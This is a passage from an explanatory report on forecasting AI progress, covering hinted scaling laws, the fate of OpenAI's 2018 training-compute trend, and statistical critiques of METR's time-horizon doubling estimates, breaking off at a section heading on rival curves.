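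A forecaster can still allow for a break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods return a single best curve, and develops a Bayesian alternative that weighs many possible curves. But if none of the data come from beyond the break, the width of such a forecast depends mainly on how likely the forecaster thought breaks were beforehand. Hu and colleagues point out that the variety of ways scores change with scale is a major obstacle to extrapolation.

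### Giving weak models hints

The methods above avoid the floor by leaving out weak models, using a loss instead of the score, or making many attempts at each problem. *Hinted Scaling Laws* describes another option, which is to make the benchmark easier in small steps until weak models start to score. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution, and in another it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. A third version mixes the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model. The hint level H is zero for the original benchmark and rises with the amount of help.

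Van Adrichem and colleagues found that scores rise smoothly with H and that more help has much the same effect as a larger model. They therefore fit one formula to all hint levels at once:

score = max(F, L + (A − L)/(1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, F is a flat floor, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Scores with hints fall on the steep part of the curve, so they show how fast the score rises with scale. Scores without hints were too close to the floor to show this. To forecast a larger model's score on the original benchmark, the researchers set H, the amount of help, to zero. The formula assumes that a given amount of help is equivalent to the same increase in scale at every score, which was more accurate for some models and types of hint than for others.

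They tested the method on the Delphi ladder, using GSM8K, and on four families of finished models, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The median error was 21 percentage points with an ordinary S-curve and 4.3 with hints. On Delphi, the version that uses a stronger model, fitted to runs of up to 10^20 FLOP, predicted the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve's prediction was 13 points too low, and 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10^22 FLOP.

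The comparison somewhat favours hints, because the main tests left out cases where every model scored above zero on the original benchmark. On Delphi, forecasts from the two versions that show parts of a solution had large errors in opposite directions beyond ten times the compute, and their average was accurate partly because these errors cancelled out.

Like checkpoints, hint levels add measurements but no new models. Forecasts were more accurate when Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra Delphi models with different random seeds. The average error over nine forecasts fell from 10.2 points with only the original seed at each compute budget to 3.3 points with several seeds at most budgets.

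Hints also require a correct worked solution to every problem, which may be hard to get for benchmarks that the best models can't yet solve. And a forecast for a pretrained model may be a poor guide to the released model's scores, because developers train models further before release. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies showing that this later training often brings out latent abilities, so models with similar amounts of training compute get widely different scores.

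## OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute

Researchers fitting a scaling law can choose which models to train, but forecasters extending a trend over time must use whatever systems others have built. An early example of such a trend is in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post about the compute used in the largest training runs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts for calibrating its methods. The 2018 trend can now be compared with more than eight years of later data.

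### Fifteen systems in five years

The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. OpenAI chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. The best-fit straight line on a logarithmic axis has a doubling time of 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. AlphaGo Zero used over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

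The post gives no confidence interval for the doubling time and no prediction interval for future systems. It gives uncertainty only for individual data points, which OpenAI aimed to estimate within a factor of two to three. Small errors in the doubling time lead to larger errors in long extrapolations. The original version of the post, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes, gave 3.5 months instead of 3.4. Over five years, compute would grow 145,000-fold with a doubling time of 3.5 months and 205,000-fold with 3.4.

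OpenAI wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", and that with enough economic incentive the trend could last several more years. It also wrote that past trends can't show how long growth will continue. A 2019 update added systems from 1959 to 2012, whose compute had doubled about every two years, but none from after 2017. OpenAI still found it difficult to be confident that the rapid growth would stop.

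### The record after 2017

By then, the compute used in the largest training runs had almost stopped growing. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that it had doubled less than once in the nearly three years since the post. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 550-fold in the 31 months between them.

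Growth later resumed at a slower rate. The table compares OpenAI's figure with estimates from larger data sets. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 milestone systems and dropped a few with unusually low compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) used about three times as many estimates. It defines frontier models as those whose training runs were among the ten largest when the models were released.

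| Source | Systems in the fit | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known, large systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5 | none |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4 | 3.8–5.3 (95%) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 of these with exceptionally high compute | 2016–2022 | 2.2 | 1.4–2.9 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 (90%) |
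| Epoch AI | frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 (90%) |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year. Its later analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, estimates 4.8-fold annual growth for frontier models since 2020. Over five years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and fivefold growth by about 3,100. OpenAI's rate would multiply it by 205,000, which is 65 to 200 times too high.

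The error was larger still if the trend was extended from the latest record, AlphaGo Zero, which used about 1.5×10^23 FLOP by OpenAI's figures. Growth from there at the 2018 rate would have reached 9×10^28 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2×10^25 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of that. The wrong growth rate accounts for a factor of roughly 90 to 300, and the rest comes from starting at a system far above the trend.

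### Refitting the 2018 data

The post gives compute estimates for 11 of the 15 systems, which is enough to see what determined the slope. It gives none for the image classifier GoogLeNet or the last three systems on the chart (a program for the video game Dota 2, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero). The table shows straight-line fits to all 11 systems and to subsets of them, with 95% intervals from the ordinary formula. The fits date each system by when its paper first appeared. If the post gives two estimates for a system, the fits use the one from counting operations.

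| Systems | Number | Growth per year | 95% interval | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with published estimates | 11 | 9.8 | 3.1–31 | 3.6 |
| Without the first two | 9 | 27 | 5.6–126 | 2.5 |
| Without DQN | 10 | 7.5 | 3.7–15 | 4.1 |
| Up to the end of 2015 | 8 | 4.4 | 0.7–28 | 5.6 |
| Up to the end of 2015, without DQN | 7 | 3.7 | 2.1–6.4 | 6.4 |

Even without the last three systems, the doubling time is 3.6 months, so the AlphaGo programs did not create the steep slope on their own. But the interval is very wide, and growth of four- to fivefold a year lies well within it. A reader who had seen the interval in 2018 would have had little reason to rely on the estimate of 11.5-fold a year.

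DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, strongly influences the fit because it used only about 0.5% as much compute as AlexNet. Leaving it out cuts the estimated growth from 9.8-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Leaving out the two earliest systems, AlexNet and one that introduced the dropout training method, raises the estimate because the line then starts near DQN's very low value.

Most of the remaining steepness comes from three systems published in autumn 2016: Google's translation system, the image classifier Xception, and Neural Architecture Search, a method that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design. They used 7 to more than 100 times the compute predicted by the line through the seven earlier systems. This could have been the start of faster growth or a single jump to a higher level, but fitting one straight line to all the points assumes a constant growth rate.

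The last row of the table relies on hindsight, because nobody in 2018 had a clear reason to drop DQN and stop at 2015. With DQN included, the data up to 2015 are compatible with anything from a slight decline to 28-fold growth a year. But OpenAI had itself divided the period into phases with different causes. Until 2014 most results used one to eight graphics processors (GPUs), and from 2014 to 2016 large training runs used 10 to 100. After that, new hardware and ways to run more work in parallel raised the limits again. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the compute available, so developers could catch up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

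### Why more systems from the same years would not have helped

Sevilla and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's sample was too small. They refitted the trend from AlexNet to AlphaZero with 31 systems instead of 15 and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 6.2. Using about twice as many systems barely changed OpenAI's estimate. Adding systems up to February 2022, for 93 in total, raised the doubling time to 5.7 months, with a narrower interval from 4.9 to 6.8.

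A separate fit to the 62 systems from AlphaZero onwards gave a doubling time of 4.5 months. Growth was therefore faster in each part than in the whole. This is possible because the line for the first part ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the second begins 20 times lower, at 5×10^19. The largest systems of the early period came near its end, which made its line steeper.

A point's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the average date, so a few unusual systems at the end of a series can affect the slope more than many in the middle. Such a group can look like a convincing trend. Compute for the seven largest-scale systems between late 2015 and the end of 2017 doubled every 3.0 months, with an R² of 0.95 and a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.5 months. For the next 15 large-scale systems, the doubling time was 8.7 months, with an interval of 5.4 to 14.6 months.

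Sevilla and colleagues consider two explanations. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or a separate class of very expensive corporate projects appeared in late 2015 and OpenAI fitted one line to both these and ordinary systems. They favour the second because it fits later developments better, but they picked the large-scale systems by eye and then chose a numerical threshold to match. Other thresholds gave similar doubling times for the large-scale systems, between 10.3 and 11.6 months.

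OpenAI's sample was especially sensitive to such projects because systems were selected by size. OpenAI listed several important results that used modest compute but left them out of the trend. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer architecture. The transformer took about as much compute to train as Seq2Seq, a translation system on the chart from three years earlier. Fitting a line through the largest systems is a reasonable way to study the frontier, but the result depends heavily on how much a few organisations decide to spend.

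This problem is worst when a trend includes only record-setting systems. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting a line to these systems because outliers are likely to dominate the fit. They found seven record-setters between 2016 and 2022, and the 95% interval for the doubling time of their training compute was 2.3 to 19.3 months. When they removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the number of record-setters rose to nine, because these two had kept later systems from setting records.

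Epoch AI reduces this sensitivity by using the ten largest models at each point in time instead of only the record holder. In its later analysis of what drives compute growth, using the top 5, 10 or 15 models made no statistically significant difference to the slope. But including the two AlphaGo systems lowered estimated growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because most of their compute went to simulating games, which makes them unusual examples of machine learning.

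The choice of sample can also matter more than the calculated interval. Using data up to June 2020, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models (90% interval 2.7 to 3.8) and 6.9-fold for frontier models (5.9 to 8.0). Both intervals exclude the four- to fivefold growth that followed. Short periods instead give wide intervals. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, the interval ran from 1.5- to 11.8-fold, which includes OpenAI's old rate.

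### A limit that needed no statistics

Simple arithmetic about cost showed in 2018 that the trend couldn't last long. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, and estimated the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. If the hardware for one run cost $5 million and compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would have to grow about eightfold a year for compute to grow 11.5-fold a year. It would reach $2.7 billion after three years and exceed the world's annual hardware budget in less than six.

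Longer training runs would have delayed the trillion-dollar point by only about a year if run lengths had grown about 1.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI also considers runs much longer than a year unlikely.

OpenAI recognised that cost would eventually limit growth but thought absolute limits were far away. Carey (2018), writing for the research project AI Impacts two months after the post, argued that experiments would soon become unaffordable if they kept growing so fast. Spending on the most expensive projects did not keep rising. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for the StarCraft program AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020.

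### Errors in the points themselves

Each compute figure is an estimate. For Google's translation system, OpenAI knew only that the production model had used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the published experiment, with one pass through it instead of ten. That implied 10 to 100 times as much compute, so OpenAI multiplied its estimate for the experiment by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. A threefold error in this estimate would change the doubling time in the 11-system fit by only about 0.1 months. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for such errors by multiplying every estimate by a random factor between one half and two in each bootstrap refit.

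Independent errors in the compute estimates partly cancel out, and an error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. Errors that grow over time do more harm because they change the slope. These have become harder to rule out because, although Epoch AI now tracks over 3,700 models, developers seldom report the compute of their leading ones. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of 3 in either direction for its most reliable estimates, 10 for the middle group and 31 for the most speculative. Some estimates are based on a model's benchmark scores, so using them to predict benchmark scores would be partly circular.

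Ritchie (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half the models in the data set have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year, so the data are weakest for the newest part of the trend. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind the company's Claude models have typically been too high.

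If estimates were accurate six years ago but have drifted steadily upwards since, so that the newest are ten times too high, true growth of 3.3-fold a year would look like 4.8-fold. Adding more models whose estimates have the same drift would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

Counting chips avoids some of this guesswork. *Slowdown After 2028* uses the size of computing clusters to estimate that the raw compute of a frontier training system grows about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. But this measures the compute developers could use, and a model may need much less. The paper also projects that one 2026 cluster will be capable of training runs of about 4×10^27 FLOP, whereas Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

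## METR's time-horizon trend

Even a perfect forecast of training compute would not show what the resulting models can do. METR's best-known trend instead measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated that this length doubles about every seven months. As in OpenAI's compute chart, the slope depends on about a dozen well-known models, but here each point is itself estimated from a statistical fit and has a large error.

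### From task results to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score. Most of the longer ones come from HCAST, a set of software, cybersecurity and machine-learning problems that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven more are eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench. The other 66 are single steps that take a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times.

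In the first stage of the analysis, Kwa and colleagues fit an S-curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes humans, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1 and a 20% chance of success on four-hour tasks.

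This is a variant of item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together. METR's version uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task as its difficulty, instead of estimating difficulty from the AI results. This lets METR fit each model separately and express its ability in minutes.

The second stage fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. In the March 2025 paper, METR used 13 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. A revised version with 12 frontier models gives 207 days. R² was at least 0.96, but a high R² alone does not show that horizons grew at a constant rate.

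Extending the line, Kwa and colleagues projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

### What the sensitivity tests covered

Many changes to the analysis made little difference, and Kwa and colleagues describe their results as largely robust. The 80% horizon's doubling time was 213 days, almost the same as the 50% horizon's. They also changed the weights of similar tasks, added random noise to the human times, used only the best or the worst human time for each task, removed RE-Bench, and replaced release dates with estimated training dates.

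The choice of period mattered much more. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, half the long-run figure. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, horizons doubled about every 70 days. Kwa and colleagues attribute at least part of this faster doubling to poor time estimates for the easiest problems. Four problems that annotators had expected to take under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

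The project began with nine models from 2023 and 2024. Kwa and colleagues judged that extrapolating from these would not be robust, because the error bars were very wide and the slope changed when they dropped the 2023 models. To extend the history further back, they wrote the very short tasks so they could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which fail nearly everything that takes a person more than a minute.

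This gave the line a much longer span but made its slope depend heavily on the oldest models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 account for roughly two thirds of Sxx, the spread of release dates in the interval formula. In a later METR note on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors writes that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds. Under ordinary least squares, that sixfold difference would change the estimated growth rate by about 16%, which is within the quoted interval but not negligible.

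### Layers of uncertainty

Each point on the chart summarises hundreds of attempts, but these attempts are far from independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If a model's repeated attempts at a task were independent given the task's length, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Running a model on the same task again therefore adds little information, much like adding another checkpoint from the same training run.

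METR's error bars account for this. Its bootstrap samples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, so extra attempts cannot make the interval misleadingly narrow.

The choice of tasks is a larger source of error, and Barry, in a March 2026 research note for METR, considers it the most important one. The suite had grown to about 230 tasks by then, but they range from one second to more than 20 hours, and the kinds of task that are common at a given length strongly affect the result. The intervals for single models often extend a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimated horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Barry suspects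 that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

The human times are also uncertain, but METR calculates its intervals as if those times were exact. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses an expert's estimate, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

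Noise in the human times widens the intervals and also inflates the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. But the correction is itself an extrapolation, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

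The last source of uncertainty is the small number of models. METR calculates its interval for the doubling time by resampling tasks and attempts while keeping the same models, so the interval reflects how the slope might change with different tasks, but not how it might change if developers had released different models.

The ordinary regression formula gives a rough estimate of that missing part. METR published horizons on its original tasks for 11 models that set records between March 2023 and November 2025. A straight line fitted to these horizons gives a doubling time of 166 days, with a 95% interval of 139 to 207, and the horizons typically differ from the line by a factor of 1.4. METR's own estimate for this period was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. The two intervals are similar in width but reflect mostly different errors, so an interval that accounted for both kinds of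 error would be wider than either.

### One steepness for all models

The first stage estimates two quantities for each model, the horizon h and the steepness β of the fitted curve. The estimate of β can distort the estimate of h. Under the fitted curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task. If it does fail a few, the fit can account for these failures only by becoming shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

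Barry showed that better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes reduced its estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

Barry used cross-validation to compare how well different curves predict, leaving out one family of tasks at a time. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model had lower error than METR's standard curve and every other alternative tested, on both measures. Estimating a separate steepness for each model evidently added more noise than information, which is overfitting even with only two parameters and about 230 tasks. In a similar test by Nguyen and Fithian, the shared steepness beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 scores.

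For Claude Opus 4.6, the shared steepness implies a horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12. Across all the reasonable curves Barry tried, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most other models were less sensitive to the choice of curve because their horizons lie further from the longest tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also questioned whether difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a flexible curve, the same for all models, to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer were hardly any more difficult for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

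Their curves predicted held-out tasks better than the shared-steepness version on all 12 scores, largely because of models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimate lies outside METR's 95% interval.

Even so, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their method also produces a score for each model's general ability that doesn't depend on the conversion to minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the horizons from the shared-steepness curve. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where its minutes are not the true horizons. This supports the trend, but it is also a reason not to put much weight on whether a particular model's horizon is 4 minutes or 10.

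### Why shared errors barely tilt the line

A trend can be much more accurate than its individual points if they all have the same error. If the human completion time for every task were twice as long as it should be, every time horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Similarly, overestimating every model's compute by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time of compute.

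Models also share much of the error from the choice of tasks. If the two-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, all models with horizons near two hours look better than they should. Suppose two models' horizons are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If their errors were independent, the ratio between the horizons would be uncertain by a factor of 2.7. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, that factor would be 1.55.

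For long forecasts, errors in the level also matter less than errors in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon is about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

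Errors that grow or shrink with task length don't cancel, because newer models have longer horizons. An error of a given size distorts the slope more when the trend line covers a narrower range of lengths. Suppose METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest. This would add one spurious doubling. Over a 10,000-fold range of lengths, or about 13 doublings, growth would look about 8% too large. The same error between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would account for 17% of the measured growth, and between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 for 42%. This is why METR, in its note on limitations, treats the long-run slope as sound but concedes, citing its own Tom Cunningham, that errors in the untimed long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

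ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks through both stages of the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons changed far more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

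ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easier ones. METR's chart would then understate the horizons of recent models, and true growth would be faster than it shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this, a record of who attempted which task.

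### How the forecast fared

When the paper appeared, there were already two candidate doubling times, 212 days for the whole period and 104 days for models from 2024. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the evidence for a faster rate at that point came from only six data points. The table projects both rates forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, which METR put at 56 minutes at the end of 2025, and compares them with later models. All horizons are in minutes.

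| Model | Released | Forecast at 212 days | Forecast at 104 days | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 | 79 | 94 (48–165) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 96 | 167 | 138 (68–281) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 135 | 334 | 173 (81–411) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 137 | 345 | 289 (110–1,268) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 174 | 562 | 719 (318–3,960), on newer tasks |

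The interval for every 2025 model includes the slower forecast, so no single result rules it out. But all four measurements are above that forecast, and because they share much of their error with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they are stronger evidence against it than the intervals are when taken separately. The faster forecast was too high for the last three models of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then exceeded both forecasts, and even the lower end of its interval is above the slower one.

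*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. The 2024 figure is nearly twice the 104 days in METR's paper, which shows that a single year of releases is too little data to determine a slope well.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

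| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 (days) | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Doubling time since 2023 (days) | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 (days) | 109 | 89 |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Since 2023, the doubling time has been about 4.3 months in the new data and 5.4 in the old. The new tasks lowered the horizons of the two early GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% but raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The ratio of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to the first GPT-4's rose from 54 to 91, about three quarters of a doubling more. Replacing tasks therefore steepened the trend since 2023, because it didn't affect all models alike. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from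 a slightly different distribution of difficulty, with a slightly different trend.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is just inside the January interval of 107 to 161 days, but it isn't a clean test of the January estimate because METR also added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

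The doubling times of 131 and 110 days both fall outside the March 2025 interval of 171 to 249 days. That interval was a reasonable estimate of the average rate since 2019, which METR still put at 196 days in early 2026. Using it to predict future models also meant assuming that the average rate would continue, which resampling tasks could not test. Whether the change is better described as a new exponential rate or a different curve is a separate question, as is whether growth has accelerated by Epoch AI's statistical test.

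### A forecast overtaken within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted how long the longest time horizon would be at the end of that year. The record at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by year-end. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40.

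This range was sensible when compared with the fitted line. The line fitted to the 11 record-setting models reaches 17 hours at the end of 2026, and the prediction-interval formula puts the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 11 and 26 hours. Cotra's forecast was higher than the line and slightly wider in relative terms.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

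Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours is still below 24, and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the test had few tasks hard enough to show where the model's success rate fell below half. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

One can still ask whether such an imprecise measurement justified the revision. About 329 days remained after the model's release. At the recent doubling time of 131 days, horizons would grow 5.7-fold in that time, from 12 hours to 68, or from the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours to 30. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, the same starting points lead to 38 and 17 hours. The old median was therefore too low for any starting horizon within the interval if the recent rate continued, but it might not have been too low at the long-run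 rate. Reaching 100 hours from 12 would require a doubling time of about 108 days, close to the rate METR reported in November.

Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure horizons through the end of 2026. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original chart, which it had updated with each new model, ended in May with Claude Mythos.

### Choosing models by name

Anyone can download METR's data and fit a new line, so forecasters can choose which models to include. A 2026 paper projected horizons to 2030 using only the 10 models, out of 32, that had "gpt" in their names. That rule excludes every model from Anthropic and Google, as well as OpenAI's o1 and o3.

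Such a rule can make the estimated trend less precise, as the 11 record-setting models show. Only five have "gpt" in their names, and none of those came out in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A line fitted to the five has a doubling time of 179 days, not far from the 166 days for all 11, but its 95% interval is wider, at 120 to 351 days compared with 139 to 207. By the end of 2030, the interval around the five-model line extends a factor of about 90 in each direction, compared with about 6 for all 11.

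Ten models would narrow the interval, especially if they included older ones. Studying a single developer can also make sense, for example to keep training methods more comparable, but a rule based on that reason would include o1 and o3. When a forecaster has only a few dozen models to choose from, it makes sense to state the selection rule before fitting and also report the result for the full set.

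### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Even a well-measured trend on METR's tasks could be a poor guide to AI's usefulness. Kwa and colleagues list several ways the tasks differ from most real jobs. A program scores every answer, no other people or agents are involved, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment changes little except through the AI model's actions. The tasks also need little background knowledge. When METR gave its contractors real problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. In a note on limitations, METR adds that developers train models extensively on automatically gradable tasks, which makes it hard to build a test from such tasks without overstating real-world performance.

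Naam (2026) makes the objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons come from converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmarks, into a time horizon, not from METR's measurements.

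METR's main reply is that realism affects how well models perform much more than how fast they improve. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria, limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, and each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8%. But progress was similar on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

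If the gap between METR's tasks and real work were a constant factor, it would push forecast dates back without changing the trend's slope. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, AI's time horizon on real work would lag its horizon on METR's tasks by about 20 months. That delay would matter a great deal to an employer, but less to someone asking whether AI will reach a given level within a decade.

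METR's reply is limited because the tasks in its messiness test are much less messy than typical research work. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. Applying the result to such work means extrapolating beyond the data in messiness too, and they accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks needed to automate software jobs. Naam reports that this is already happening, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from one company is not much evidence for a lasting difference in slope, but one would expect a widening gap if METR's reply were wrong.

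METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are much weaker at judgment than at coding. To find out whether the two are also improving at different rates, METR would have to repeat the same tasks with several later generations of models.

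## Exponential, faster or levelling off: rival curves through the same points

Most forecasts based on METR's data assume that time horizons will keep growing exponentially, and differ mainly in the doubling time. Other researchers have fitted different types of curve to much the same points, including one that reaches infinity in late 2028 and one that levels off at about three and a half hours.

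### A curve that reaches infinity

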